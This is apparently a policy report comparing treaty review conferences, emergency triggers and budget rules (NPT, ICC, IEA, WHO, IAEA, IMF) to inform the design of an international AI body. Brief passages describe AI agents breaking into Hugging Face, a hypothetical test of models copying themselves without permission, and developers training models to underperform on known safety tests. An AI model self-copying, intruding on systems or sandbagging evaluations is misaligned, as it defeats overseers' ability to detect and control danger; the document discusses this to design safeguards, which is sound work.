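Liechtenstein's diplomats led several years of talks, many of them at Princeton University. By 2009 a working group had agreed on a definition of the crime of aggression, according to *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression* (Kreß, 2018). The definition covers leaders who plan or carry out a state attack that manifestly violates the UN Charter. The 2010 review conference in Kampala, Uganda, could therefore concentrate on when the International Criminal Court would have jurisdiction. Delegates adopted the package by consensus after stopping the conference clocks on the last night.

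To reach agreement, members accepted a further delay. The court could act only after 30 members had ratified the amendments and two-thirds of all members had made another decision, no earlier than 2017. When members met in December 2017, they still disagreed about whether the court could try nationals of members that had not ratified.

In *The Activation of the Crime of Aggression in Perspective* (EJIL: Talk!), Nikolas Stürchler, a Swiss official, describes the final talks. Activation needed 82 votes, barely 100 delegations were in the room, and the court's members had never put a resolution to a vote. Most of them thought postponement would mean permanent delay. This gave the few governments that wanted to exempt members that had not ratified great bargaining power. In an earlier debate, 37 of the 46 speakers had favoured leaving the question open, rejected the full exemption or been willing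 to explore a compromise. The holdouts got the full exemption anyway, and the court's jurisdiction over the crime began in July 2018.

The Kampala conference had also scheduled a review of the amendments seven years after that date. When members met in July 2025, 49 of the 125 had ratified the amendments and the court had opened no investigations into aggression, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed an amendment that would let the court act if either the attacked state or the suspect's state had accepted its jurisdiction over aggression. France, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Japan were among those that blocked progress, according to the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression's *Outcome of the Special Session* (2025). Members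 postponed the proposal to another session in 2029.

### Reviews that changed little

**The UN Charter.** In 1945 many smaller countries disliked the veto that the Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council. As a concession, Article 109(3) put a proposal for a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955 if none had met by then. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could call the conference, and no permanent member could veto it. Both bodies voted in favour, but the Assembly said only that the conference should meet at "an appropriate time" and asked a committee to suggest a date. The committee kept recommending delay, and the conference has never met. It might have achieved little anyway, because all five permanent members would have had to ratify any amendment.

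Only four of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 11 review conferences have ended with an agreed assessment of how members are carrying out the treaty, most recently in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

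The latest conference also ended without agreement, on 22 May 2026. The United States insisted that the final document criticize Iran's nuclear programme. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four versions of the text but did not put the last one forward for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

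By then the text contained few demands. Delegates had removed references to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle countries to keep such weapons indefinitely. The United States proposed separately adopting the section on improving the review process, but Russia and China objected. Members' legal duties are unchanged, and the next conference is in 2031.

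**The Biological Weapons Convention.** The 1972 convention has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a verification protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and company secrets at risk. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Yet when members met for their scheduled review a few weeks later, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

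Members did not agree to discuss verification seriously again until the 2022 review conference, which set up a working group. By late August 2026 the group had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure could mislead, because the group works by consensus and no paragraph is final unless members accept the whole report. The draft would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to help members cooperate. It would continue discussions on verification but would not create an inspectorate.

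The group's last five working days begin on 7 December 2026. Its chair warned that if the group's report leaves too much for later, some decisions may have to wait for the 2032 review conference, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He also told delegates that researchers had recently used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety on preventing accidents and long-term contamination. Its objectives would have applied to new nuclear plants and to the search for improvements at old ones. In April 2014, two-thirds of the members present and voting at a regular review meeting sent the proposal to a special conference. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them, according to Swissinfo.

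The special conference lasted one day, 9 February 2015. Two-thirds of all members could have adopted the amendment, but the members had already decided to proceed by consensus. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, said too many countries would have been unable to ratify it, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reports. Members unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

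The outcome still kept much of the Swiss text for new plants, but it asked only for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones. Governments also agreed to describe their progress in the reports that other members examine at review meetings, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Wanner called the outcome a success in a statement from his agency, ENSI, but told Bloomberg that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved.

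### Deadlines, votes, drafts and shocks

Four things might help a review conference succeed: a deadline with consequences, a rule that lets a majority decide, a text prepared in advance, and a recent shock. The table compares the cases that have a result.

| Case | Deadline with consequences | Majority could decide | Text ready | Recent shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty extension, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: Iraq and North Korea | Indefinite extension |
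| Crime of aggression, 2010 | No | Yes, two-thirds | Mostly | No | Amendments adopted |
| Crime of aggression, 2017 | Partly: delay probably meant never | Yes, two-thirds | Yes | No | Jurisdiction activated, with exemptions |
| Crime of aggression, 2025 | No | Yes, two-thirds | Yes | Yes: invasion of Ukraine | Postponed to 2029 |
| UN Charter, 1955 | No | To call the conference | No | No | Never held |
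| Biological weapons, 2001 | No | No | Yes | Yes: anthrax letters | Talks collapsed |
| Nuclear safety, 2015 | No | Yes, two-thirds | Yes | Yes: Fukushima | Non-binding declaration |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes: war with Iran | No agreement |

A recent shock has the weakest record of leading to binding changes. All four conferences that followed a clear shock failed to adopt one, while the two successful meetings on aggression had no such shock. This does not prove that shocks do harm, but they can divide participants. In 2026, the governments that had just fought each other had to agree on a description of the dispute. Fukushima caused no such quarrel, but members did not consider the amendment until almost four years later.

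A prepared text seems useful but not enough to secure agreement. In Kampala, it let delegates spend their time on the remaining dispute. In 2026, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a very early first draft brought governments remarkably close to agreement, but they still failed to reach it.

In all three successes, the rules allowed a majority to decide, although nobody voted on the outcome. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged opponents to bargain. But members could also have voted on nuclear safety in 2015 and did not. They knew that a vote could not make the losing governments ratify, and the conference president, Rafael Grossi, warned against creating two sets of rules. A majority vote is more useful when the decision takes effect without ratification, as it did in 1995.

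The evidence that a deadline helps is encouraging but comes mainly from one conference. Powerful governments' interests could also explain the successes. The nuclear powers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue, and governments that feared prosecution for aggression could stay outside the court's jurisdiction. By contrast, the failed proposals for biological weapons inspections and stricter rules for old reactors would have burdened the United States. No meeting in the table made a powerful government accept a burdensome new duty against its will.

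### Expiry dates for an AI body

An expiry date gives the most bargaining power to the governments that would mind expiry least. In 1995 the nuclear powers badly wanted an extension, so other countries could get promises from them. In 2017 the supporters of activation had more to lose from delay, so they made the concessions.

Founders of an AI body should therefore choose carefully what expires. If the whole body would close after five years unless members renewed it, an American or Chinese government that disliked it could wait for it to close. The founders could instead attach the expiry date to something the leading countries value. For instance, members might accept one another's safety tests, so a company could test a model once and sell it in all their markets. That arrangement could lapse after five years unless members agreed on the next step, such as outside checks on the tests.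 This would work only if companies valued the wider market more than they disliked the checks.

The General Assembly will review the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue in the session that begins in September 2027, which is a milder version of an expiry date. The Assembly can decide by vote, so no single government can block their renewal. But the United States and China might be content to see them end, in which case supporters would have little to bargain with.

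### Five-year, yearly and special meetings

A five-year review gives governments time to collect evidence, prepare a text and send ministers. Its main drawback for AI is delay. If agents' capacity for software tasks kept doubling every seven months, the slower end of the UN panel's estimate, it would grow about 380-fold between two conferences. If a conference failed, governments would have to wait another five years for the next one.

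Five-year reviews don't necessarily take less meeting time than annual ones, either. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally hold three two-week preparatory sessions before each four-week conference, for a total of about 50 working days every five years. A one-week annual meeting would take 25 days over the same period.

Yearly meetings suit test methods, reporting rules and other details that members can change by vote. If members fail to agree one year, they can try again the next. But small countries would struggle to send experts every time, and ministers would probably stay away, so the officials who attended might have no authority to accept anything important. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are divided over whether to receive scientific reports every year or at their five-yearly conference. Even a year can be a long wait. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI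 ended on 7 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, and the next one is in May 2027.

A special conference could meet while an incident still had governments' attention, as the IAEA's did after Chernobyl. It would also be the most politically difficult option. Investigators might not yet know the cause, and the country where the incident began would be there defending itself. Officials would also have to drop other work at short notice, so members might stop taking such meetings seriously if any member could call one over a minor escape. Founders could require a request from a third of the members, a first meeting within 60 days and an agenda limited to the incident.

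A special conference could establish the facts and recommend immediate steps, and the next yearly meeting could vote on changes to the annexes. Members could leave inspections and other powers that need ratification to the five-year conference, but they should be able to hold that conference early by majority vote. Otherwise a government that opposed stronger powers could cite the fixed date as a reason to wait.

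## Emergency triggers agreed in advance

A special conference could meet soon after an incident, but it would still have to decide what to do. Founders could settle part of that in advance with an emergency trigger, a condition that activates special powers or duties when it is met. They would need to choose the condition, who decides whether it has been met, which powers or duties it activates, whether these take effect automatically or need a vote, and how the emergency ends.

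An emergency trigger can be a measured threshold or a judgement. A threshold is harder to dispute but may be based on the wrong measure. People making a judgement can consider all the circumstances, but political considerations may also influence them. The table shows how four existing arrangements work.

| Arrangement | Condition | Who decides | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
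| Oil sharing, 1974 | Supplies fall by 7 per cent | Agency staff, unless a large majority of governments blocks them | Compulsory cuts in consumption and sharing of oil | Staff find that supplies have recovered |
| Oil stock releases, 1984 | A significant loss of world supply | Governments | Members sell emergency stocks or use less oil | Members have released the agreed amount |
| International health emergency, 2005 | An "extraordinary event" that could spread between countries | The head of WHO, after hearing experts | Non-binding recommendations | The head of WHO declares it over |
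| EU temporary protection, 2001 | A "mass influx" of displaced people | EU ministers, by qualified majority | Residence permits, access to work, housing and schooling | A time limit or a ministers' vote |

### The oil-sharing system

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers cut exports. During that crisis, the importers could respond jointly only if they all agreed, so they wanted technical staff to trigger the next response.

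Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1974), the staff must make a finding when members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 per cent of their normal consumption. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent, and members with more than their share of the remaining oil must supply those with less. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent. A separate trigger protects individual countries. For example, a country that normally uses a million barrels a day and loses 100,000 of them would absorb the first 70,000 of the loss, and the other members would supply 30,000.

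Government representatives have about eight days to review the finding, and members must act within another 15 days unless they vote to stop the process. According to the IEA's history of its first two decades, blocking a finding required about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60 per cent of the votes. In 1994 neither the United States nor the European Union could have blocked one alone.

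Applying the numerical threshold still required judgement. Staff had to estimate how much oil would arrive in the coming months. In 1980 the agency's head also told governments that the trigger was not meant for strikes, ordinary market movements or brief shortages.

The first serious test came with the Iranian revolution and the war between Iraq and Iran. In 1979 the expected shortfall was about two million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of members' consumption, which was below the threshold. The trigger measured only lost supply, but prices doubled that year and reached about $40 a barrel in 1980, causing severe economic damage.

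Sweden did report a loss of more than 7 per cent and asked for help in May 1979. Too few governments supported the request, so the member governments told the staff to investigate. The staff blamed a hard winter, Swedish price controls and reduced Soviet deliveries, among other things. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased before anyone activated the system.

In 1984 members adopted a looser procedure for releasing emergency stocks together. Releasing stocks puts more oil on the market straight away and calms buyers, whereas sharing would have required oil companies to redirect cargoes in monthly rounds. But governments must first make a political decision, which the founders had tried to avoid. In 1995 members agreed that they would normally consider stock releases and similar measures first, even when a supply loss exceeded 7 per cent.

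Governments can make a political decision in advance, as members of the International Energy Agency did before the 1991 Gulf War. On 11 January, they adopted a plan to provide 2.5 million barrels of oil a day, with a set contribution from each country. The agency's head activated it on 17 January, the day the air campaign began. No formula triggered the plan, but governments had already settled the most difficult questions.

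### The oil disruption of 2026

The war that began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed. Argus Media reported that early in the crisis the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, called the situation a temporary logistical disruption and said there were no plans for collective action. On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, the largest release in the agency's history (IEA, 2026, *IEA Member countries to carry out largest ever oil stock release*).

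World oil production fell by 12.8 million barrels a day between February and April, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026). This was about 12 per cent of production. The 1974 test concerns members' own supplies, so the world figure does not show whether they had passed the threshold. Even in a disruption this large, governments relied on stock releases.

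The response was quick but covered only part of the loss. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October. That averages 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision, about an eighth of April's loss. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) says the stocks, alternative routes and adaptable refineries together prevented much worse effects. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that diesel still reached record prices in many markets, and that members agreed in October to speed up the remaining releases and put diesel first.

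Members could act within 11 days because they already had the oil. The agency requires most of them to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and in March they had more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency reserves. This permanent duty to hold stocks has proved more useful than the trigger. For AI, a declaration of emergency might achieve little without the equivalent preparations: an up-to-date list of large data centres, officials who can be reached at night, and a tested way to suspend a model.

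### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. They must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The head of WHO then consults the affected country and a committee of experts before making the final decision on whether the event is an international emergency.

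Between 2009 and 2024, WHO's heads declared eight such emergencies, and several of the declarations were controversial. In 2014, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak, when the disease had killed over 900 people. Internal emails later showed that officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. During the next large Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019.

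The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided over whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. The WHO declared one a week later. An independent panel concluded that it could have done so by 22 January. But many governments did little in February even after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

WHO has also been accused of overreacting. In 2009 it declared an emergency over swine flu and later raised a separate pandemic alert to its highest level, which activated vaccine contracts that some European governments had signed in advance. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of causing unjustified alarm and wasting public money. A review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing. In 2022 the head of WHO declared an emergency over mpox although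 nine members of the expert committee opposed it and six were in favour, so a committee vote would have prevented the declaration.

A WHO emergency declaration has limited legal effects. WHO issues temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore, as many did when they restricted travel in early 2020. Governments that significantly disrupt international traffic must explain their reasons to WHO. The recommendations lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, but renewal can become routine. The polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force in late 2025.

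In March 2020 the head of WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning in the regulations, but it attracted far more attention than the emergency declaration in January. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. It covers infectious diseases that are spreading widely, or are likely to, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption. The situation must also require faster and fairer international action involving all parts of government.

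The new category adds few duties by itself. Its strongest consequence is in the separate Pandemic Agreement, under which participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Since that agreement is not in force, the more serious alert does not trigger the main response governments planned for it.

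### The EU's Temporary Protection Directive

After the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo, the EU adopted a directive in 2001 that lets it protect large groups of displaced people without first examining each asylum claim. The directive applies to a "mass influx" but sets no number for one. The European Commission must propose activation, and ministers decide by qualified majority, which now means at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

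In 2015 more than a million people reached Europe, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. Governments disagreed bitterly about where the new arrivals should live, and the Commission never proposed activating the directive. In 2020 the Commission proposed repealing it.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission made its proposal on 2 March, and ministers approved it unanimously two days later. The refugees came from a neighbouring country whose citizens could already travel in the EU without visas, so governments could let them choose where to go instead of having to agree on quotas. They also had much greater political support than the refugees of 2015.

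A dormant power can therefore still work after two decades. Ministers still had to reach political agreement, but once they had, the directive already contained the rules on residence, work and schooling. Members of an AI treaty could likewise ratify now a power to order a temporary pause, then activate it later by vote. But that power could go unused through several serious incidents, and members might repeal it before an incident that would have persuaded them to use it.

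The directive also shows how a temporary measure can last. It provides for one year of protection, which can be extended, though most lawyers had expected a limit of three years in total. In 2025 ministers extended protection for Ukrainians until March 2027, five years after they activated the directive.

### What an AI trigger could measure

**Training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to measure, and a company can estimate it before training starts. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the compute threshold every year and another to review it every couple of months. But large training runs are routine for frontier developers, so compute is better for choosing which models to test than for declaring an emergency.

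A compute threshold also misses changes made after training. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes how researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can make such changes.

**Tests of dangerous capabilities** measure the danger more directly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) examines policies in which a company commits to specific protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have proposed "yellow lines" that call for closer oversight and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside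 earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require these policies as part of preparing for AI emergencies.

Their comparison with European and American rules suggests that experts from rival countries could agree on much of what to test. But a survey they cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results, and eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety policies had not done so.

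Test results can also be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts. Such trials take time, so a treaty would also need a rule for uncertain cases. Anthropic faced such a case in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level.

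In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may fall behind. This is a good argument for an international trigger, which could stop rivals at the same time. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would use test results as such a trigger.

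**A confirmed incident** is the most persuasive evidence, but it comes after something has gone wrong, and confirmation takes time. Ten days passed before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, so a trigger that required proof of which model was responsible could not have been met sooner. A trigger that required only a report of an intrusion by unidentified AI agents could have been met four days earlier, when Hugging Face announced the break-in.

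Governments could borrow some existing definitions. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Chinese guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity. The United States and China could start with definitions like these when setting alert thresholds for their new incident channel.

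### A trigger that goes wrong

Suppose members of an AI body agree to test every model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. In a sealed environment, they give each model 100 tasks in which it could copy itself to another computer without permission. If it copies itself in 20 or more, its developer must stop training it. Members consider a model dangerous if it would copy itself at least 20 per cent of the time over many such tasks.

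A model that would succeed only 15 per cent of the time in the long run still has an 11 per cent chance of reaching 20 successes by luck, if the tasks are equally difficult and independent. With ten such models a year, members should expect a false alarm to cause about one mistaken pause a year. After a few of these, they might start to ignore the test.

The test could miss a second model that would succeed 25 per cent of the time, because it has a 10 per cent chance of scoring below 20. Members could also miss a third model entirely because its developer used only 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The developer could publish the weights, and someone else could later train the model to copy itself, without either step triggering a test.

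**Staying just below the limit.** A company trains a fourth model with 9.9 × 10²⁶ calculations, releases it, and then uses another 9 × 10²⁶ to improve it under a new name. Each run is below the limit, but together they use 1.89 × 10²⁷. Members could close this gap by counting all the training that a model and its predecessors have received. The company might then train the model to do badly on the known tasks, so the testers would also need to keep some tasks secret and change them often.

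Changing the passing score or repeating the test would reduce one kind of error and increase the other:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of a false alarm for the 15 per cent model | Chance of missing the 25 per cent model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 successes in one test | 11 per cent | 10 per cent |
| At least 20 successes in each of two tests | 1 per cent | 19 per cent |
| At least 15 successes in one test | 54 per cent | Under 1 per cent |

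The best rule depends on what follows the alarm. If the developer only has to notify other members and allow more tests, a false alarm does little harm, and 15 successes would be a sensible threshold. A long pause is expensive for the developer, so members would probably insist on stronger evidence. They could use both thresholds, like the yellow and red lines in the Shanghai proposal. Staff should also be able to order a test of a smaller model if they have specific reasons for concern.

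### Who decides, and how the pause ends

The oil and health systems suggest that officials use a trigger more readily when its consequences are light. The IEA never activated compulsory sharing in the two decades its history covers, while WHO's heads declared eight emergencies that led mainly to recommendations. Four arrangements are too few to prove this, but it would make sense for an AI body to let its staff take steps with light consequences on their own. They could alert all members, require the developer to keep its records, and call a special conference.

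Members could adapt the IEA's rule so that a staff finding triggers a pause unless a large majority votes to block it. No single government could then prevent a pause by withholding its vote. But the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, or ignore an order they had opposed. A body that needed their approval to order a pause would be easier to found but less likely to order one in time.

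An expiry date would reassure companies that a pause would not last for ever, but if the pause simply lapsed after 30 days, the developer could wait and then carry on with a model that was still dangerous. The oil agreement ties the end of the emergency to a finding that supplies have recovered. An AI treaty could similarly require the developer to fix the fault and pass a new test before the pause ended. If the test result remained unclear, the treaty could require a vote every 30 days on whether to continue the pause.

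## How budgets and voting rules limit later growth

An international AI body could have the power to order tests or a pause in an emergency but too few staff to carry them out. Its members decide how many staff it can afford, and the budget and voting rules in its founding agreement determine how easily they can raise that number later.

Most international organizations get their income from assessed and voluntary contributions. Members must pay assessed contributions, which follow an agreed scale usually linked to the size of their economies. Donors can attach conditions to voluntary contributions or stop making them. The largest contributors often try to limit assessed contributions. Under zero real growth, the budget rises only with inflation, so the organization can buy the same amount every year. Under zero nominal growth, the budget stays fixed in dollars, and inflation slightly reduces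 what the organization can buy each year.

### The IAEA's long budget freeze

In the IAEA's 1985 budget debate, Belgium's delegate called a planned increase of about 10 per cent unacceptable and asked for zero growth. From that year on, members generally held the agency's regular budget to zero real growth, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The largest contributors imposed this practice, which no treaty required.

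The nuclear material under the agency's supervision increased by 80 per cent between 1989 and 1996, or about 9 per cent a year, as countries such as South Africa and Argentina accepted inspections. By GAO's measure, the regular budget for inspections grew by only 2.3 per cent a year after inflation. The agency coped partly by becoming more efficient, cutting the cost of supervising enough material for one bomb by 28 per cent after inflation. But surveillance cameras were failing, and the agency said this was why it had missed its inspection goals for some of the most dangerous material.

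The United States paid for much of what the regular budget did not cover. Voluntary contributions to inspections rose from $3.8 million in 1989 to $19.5 million in 1997, and the United States gave 87 per cent of the 1997 total. These contributions helped the agency get around the cap, even though Washington was one of the cap's main defenders, and they gave Washington more say over how the agency spent the money.

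GAO recommended that the State Department reconsider the policy. American officials replied that an exception for the IAEA would weaken their case for tight budgets elsewhere, and that Congress wanted to limit total payments to international organizations. Developing countries also expected the agency to balance inspections with technical aid, so each extra dollar for inspections would have to be matched by another for other programmes. After its review, the government decided against an exception.

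After crises, members gave the IAEA new tasks much sooner than new money. When Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, they approved stronger inspections but expected savings to cover the cost. After the attacks of September 2001, they approved a programme against nuclear terrorism but left voluntary donors to fund it. The programme needed $11.4 million for 2003, but donors had pledged only $400,000 by July 2002, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2003* (2002). This shortfall and older ones left $32.9 million of core work without funding, equal to 13 per cent of the regular budget.

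Members relaxed the freeze in July 2003, 12 years after the discovery in Iraq. They added $15 million to a budget of $245 million, and the increase was due to reach $25 million by 2007. The agency had asked for $27 million in the first year. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) lists what members traded for the deal. Poorer countries could put off paying a larger share of inspection costs, countries receiving technical aid stopped paying certain charges for it, and members in debt to the agency got ten years to pay instead of five.

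The IAEA later said that members had agreed to the increase because its inspection system might otherwise have failed, and that the money did not cover ageing laboratories and equipment. When North Korea shut down nuclear facilities in 2007, the agency had to raise money at short notice to check them. A later American-led campaign for a bigger budget raised it by only 2.7 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*.

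### A 50-million-dollar body after ten years

Suppose the founders of an AI body give it $50 million a year for ten tasks that cost $5 million each, such as maintaining one set of tests or investigating one type of incident. Members then agree on zero nominal growth, inflation runs at 3 per cent a year, and after a crisis they double the tasks to 20.

After ten years, the budget is worth 50 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ = $37.2 million at founding prices. Divided among 20 tasks, that is $1.86 million each, or 37 per cent of the original amount per task. The table compares this with two more generous rules.

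| Budget rule | Budget in year ten | Value at founding prices | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero nominal growth | $50 million | $37.2 million | $1.86 million |
| Zero real growth | $67.2 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Growth with inflation and tasks | $134.4 million | $100 million | $5 million |

Even zero real growth would halve the money for each task. If the body cut its costs by 28 per cent through greater efficiency, as the IAEA did, each task would still need $3.6 million, nearly twice what zero nominal growth provides. The inflation rate assumed in the example is also probably too low, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

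To fund all 20 tasks properly, the body would need another $84.4 million a year from voluntary donors. Those donors would then pay for 63 per cent of its work and could decide which tasks it neglected.

### The World Health Organization's dependence on donors

In 2020–21, assessed contributions covered only 16 per cent of WHO's approved budget. Members set up a working group on the problem in January 2021, during the pandemic, according to *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*, published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions gradually to half of the base budget by 2030–31. The crisis led to better funding, but members gave themselves most of a decade to provide it.

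WHO's member states approved a first increase of 20 per cent in their mandatory contributions in 2023 and a second in May 2025, despite objections from some countries. By then the United States, the largest donor, had given notice that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

The second increase was worth $229.6 million over two years, according to Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back*. That implies total dues of about $1.38 billion. The United States would have owed 22 per cent of this. Unless the other members divide the American share among themselves, they owe about $1.07 billion, which is less than the $1.15 billion due from all members, including the United States, over the previous two years. The increase was therefore too small to replace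 the American dues, and American voluntary contributions had been much larger. The target for the end of the decade is $2.182 billion, about twice what the remaining members owe now.

Compulsory dues protect an organization from donors who change their minds about a project, but not from a large member that leaves. An AI body that got a fifth or more of its income from the United States would be vulnerable to a US withdrawal.

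### How voting rules let members block growth

Under consensus, any member can block a decision. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 countries negotiate arms control treaties, needs consensus even to agree on its yearly programme of work. A commission reporting to the IAEA in 2008 noted that the conference had made no progress for a decade, and the conference has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty there in 1996, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Governments can sometimes get around a deadlock by moving to another forum, but this does not strengthen the original body.

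The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, uses weighted voting. Each member pays in a quota, and a larger quota gives it more votes. In December 2010, after the financial crisis, governments agreed to double the quotas and move more than 6 per cent of quota shares to emerging economies and other underrepresented members.

The quota increase needed the consent of members with 70 per cent of the quotas. But governments had tied it to an amendment concerning the IMF's board, which needed approval from three-fifths of members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). The United States had 16.74 per cent of the votes, so the amendment could not pass without its approval. The Obama administration supported the reform, but Congress did not authorize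 it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. Linking the two measures had allowed one country's legislature to delay both for five years.

The same thing has happened again. In December 2023, governors representing 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a further 50 per cent increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023). The increase needs consent from members with 85 per cent of the quotas, so it cannot take effect without the United States, which has 17.42 per cent. An American spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out, David Lawder reported for Reuters. By the summer, the deadline for consent had moved to November 2026, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*.

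Under qualified-majority voting, no single member has a veto. The IAEA's Statute lets two-thirds of the members voting set the budget, so the many countries that pay little could have outvoted the few that pay a lot. They still accepted the budget freeze for 18 years, probably because a majority can approve a budget but cannot make a large contributor pay its share. In 1985 the US Congress threatened to reduce American payments to the UN unless large contributors got more say over spending. The next year the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget's size, although it could have passed the budget by a two-thirds vote.

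The table shows how these rules would work in an AI body that used the UN's current scale of dues, under which the United States owes 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. The last row shows a possible compromise.

| Rule for increasing the budget | Could the United States or China block it alone? | Could they block it together? |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | Yes |
| 85 per cent of votes, weighted by dues | Yes | Yes |
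| Two-thirds of members | No | No, but they could refuse to pay |
| Two-thirds of members, who also owe two-thirds of the dues | No | Yes |

The compromise would prevent one rival from blocking growth that the other supported. It would also protect large contributors more than counting members' votes equally would, which might make them less likely to withhold money.

### Remedies for an AI body

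**A crisis reserve.** In 2008 the IAEA proposed a contingency fund that members would pay for through their dues. If members of the AI body paid an extra 5 per cent on its $50 million annual budget for five years, the reserve would reach $12.5 million. Doubling the body's work would cost another $50 million a year, so the reserve would cover three months of the expansion. That is enough time to investigate an incident and hire some temporary staff, but members would still have to agree on permanent funding.

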